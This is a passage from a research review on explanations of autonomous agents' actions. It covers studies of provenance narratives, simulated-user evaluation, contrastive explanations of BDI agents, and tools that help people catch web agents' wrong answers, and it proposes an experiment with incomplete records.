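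These ratings don't show whether readers knew what had happened. Richardson also acknowledges that identifiers are ambiguous, so nobody can guarantee that sentences built from them are correct. The step that made the text more fluent could therefore have introduced errors.

*Understanding Provenance* (2026) describes a study closer to a real decision. Twenty-five experts judged five predictions about tax compliance while viewing the chain of evidence behind each one, with its weights and uncertainty. On five-point scales, understanding averaged 3.34 and trust 3.38, and the correlation between them was 0.394. The experts accepted 80% of the confident, correct predictions and 72–80% of the borderline or mixed ones, which the paper describes as appropriate caution. But for a single case judged by 25 people, the difference between 80% and 72% is only two acceptances. All the experts saw the explanations,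 so the results can't show whether they would have judged differently without them.

Li, Belghith and colleagues (2021) found in *CrowdTrace* that analysts could also use provenance to audit and refine a multi-step analysis, though crowd workers, not an autonomous agent, had done the analysis.

### A chatbot tested on simulated users

*Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo, Polat and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype chatbot that builds an explanation together with the user. It explains the output of a program that learns from examples to define a category, such as actors who have won an Oscar. The chatbot's software adds the provenance of the definition, including its data sources, to the language model's prompt. Unlike the reader of a fixed text, the user can then ask follow-up questions to clear up misunderstandings.

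In the test, language models rather than people played six kinds of user, including a business strategist and a "data sceptic", and discussed ten definitions with the chatbot for up to three turns. Another language model scored the conversations from 1 to 5. Average scores ranged from 4.2 to 5.0 for correctness and from 3.0 to 4.0 for depth and completeness, depending on the simulated user.

The data sceptic's conversations averaged full marks for correctness. In a published example, the sceptic asks how the definition treats an actor who won an Oscar for something other than acting. The chatbot replies that the metadata has no information on this, which it says suggests that the definition covers only acting awards. That may be right, but it is a guess from missing information. A judge with the same background knowledge as the chatbot could easily make the same guess and find no error.

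Simulated users make it cheap to test many kinds of reader, but they don't behave like people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators. The simulated users were too cooperative, lacked realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so researchers can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

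Both comparisons concern people using agents to complete tasks, but the weakness probably matters at least as much for explanations, because the readers who most need them may be confused, busy or impatient. A high score shows that one language model rated another's text highly, which does not establish that an operator would change the right setting after reading it. Kalo and colleagues warn that their simulated users do not necessarily substitute for human behaviour, and suggest checking whether the scores match performance on real tasks.

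### Short and full accounts of an action

The nearest evidence on how people judge short and full accounts of an autonomous system's action comes from *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026). The paper studies belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which choose plans using explicit goals and beliefs about the world. Its explanations come from the agent's tree of goals and plans, not from a provenance graph, so they can state the agent's preferences, which a record of its data and actions may not contain.

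In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you do that?" has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, a colleague who has a coffee machine, was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

A contrastive explanation gives the reason the agent did one thing instead of another. If someone asks why the agent used its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer needs only two of the six parts: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

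The experiment assigned people at random to full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Winikoff analysed the answers of 104 people, who read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. These were the median trust ratings on a five-point scale:

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |
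| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |

Another passage in the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, but they are the lowest either way. Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones for both systems (p = 0.009 and p = 0.042). Neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read no explanation were significantly more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read the full one. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations can reduce trust.

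The results for understanding were weaker. Readers of contrastive explanations rated their own understanding significantly higher in only one scenario (p = 0.041). Six independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result by chance about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26).

When participants saw both versions side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two, with no clear preference in the others. In one scenario where they preferred the full version, the short contrastive version explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Readers who had never thought of tossing it may have found this odd, so letting the user name the alternative is safer.

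The participants didn't have to predict what either system would do next or correct a mistake. Both systems were trustworthy, so the extra trust that contrastive explanations produced was deserved. The experiment can't show whether these explanations would also have raised trust in a faulty system.

### Confidence without accuracy

In two studies from 2026, participants tried to find errors in the finished work of web-browsing agents. The displays they used resemble incident-based explanations because they connect an answer to the actions and pages it came from, though neither study used PROV.

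In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first gave 12 people three kinds of summary of an agent's work. Participants recognized 39% of the agent's wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of its actions (the design most like a provenance graph), 52% with text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable.

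The researchers then linked the checklist to the agent's full trace and tested it with 12 new people. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested a tool that reopens the web pages an agent relied on, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. A user could see, for example, that the agent had searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and correct the search on the spot. In both studies, everyone used the new interface for half the tasks and a more basic one for the rest, and half of the agent's answers were wrong.

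| | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 | 14 |
| Correct responses, basic interface | 72.9% | 75.0% |
| Correct responses, new interface | 77.1% | 82.1% |
| Confidence out of 7, basic interface | 4.17 | 4.82 |
| Confidence out of 7, new interface | 4.60 | 6.05 |

Accuracy rose by two correct responses out of 48 in the first study and by four out of 56 in the second. The first gain has an effect size of 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.94), and the second isn't statistically significant (p = 0.29). Confidence rose more clearly in the second study (p < 0.001). In the first study, it rose most among people who had accepted a wrong answer, from 3.64 to 4.82, an effect of 0.85 standard deviations.

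The new interfaces saved time. With HANSEL, for instance, people who answered correctly took 130 seconds on average instead of 168. An organisation could reasonably adopt such a tool for its speed, but shouldn't treat its users' greater confidence as a sign that they are catching more errors.

A fluent narrative could have the same effect with less justification, because it can seem complete even when the record behind it is not. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested readers of machine-learning explanations separately on what the explanations stated and what they left unspecified. Readers over-interpreted what was unspecified, and those who were better at reading graphs did no better on this part. None of these studies varied only the fluency of a text, so the danger is plausible but not yet demonstrated for provenance narratives.

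### A test with deliberately incomplete records

Researchers could measure this danger by removing the trigger from some records before generating the explanations:

1. Collect incidents with a known trigger, which the researchers planted and confirmed with a counterfactual test.
2. Make two altered copies of each record. One omits the trigger, as when the record of the 400-box order lacked the budgeting agent's request. The other has a node in its place that says "message received, content not recorded".
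3. Present each of the three records both as a fluent narrative and as a plain list of the same facts.
4. Assign readers at random, and warn them all that records may have gaps. Give one more group no explanation.
5. Ask what set off the action, what the agent would do if a certain input changed, and what the reader would change to prevent a repeat. Allow "the record doesn't settle this" as an answer.
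6. Ask how confident readers are in each answer, then ask separately about trust and satisfaction.

Readers can't name a request they never saw, so with the trigger missing, the correct answer to the first question is that the record doesn't settle it. Let A be the share of correct answers and C the average confidence among readers of these records. The narrative is misleading if

C(narrative) > C(list) while A(narrative) ≤ A(list).

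The records with a visible gap would show whether marking missing evidence makes readers more careful. The group without an explanation also matters because in Winikoff's experiment a full explanation sometimes did worse than none.

Ordinary consumers can take part in this kind of test. The British financial regulator, the FCA, ran an online experiment on whether people could spot credit decisions that were wrong because of incorrect data or flawed logic. But reliably detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% takes about 290 people per group if each gives one answer.

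Readers in these studies should also have another task to do. Zhang and colleagues' participants worked with a researcher present and knew they had to submit correct answers, so they probably checked more than people would under ordinary conditions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants in an online study often spent little time on the explanations. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking their agents' work instead of reviewing it in full. An operator supervising a dozen vehicles would have even less time to notice that a well-written explanation had left out the trigger.
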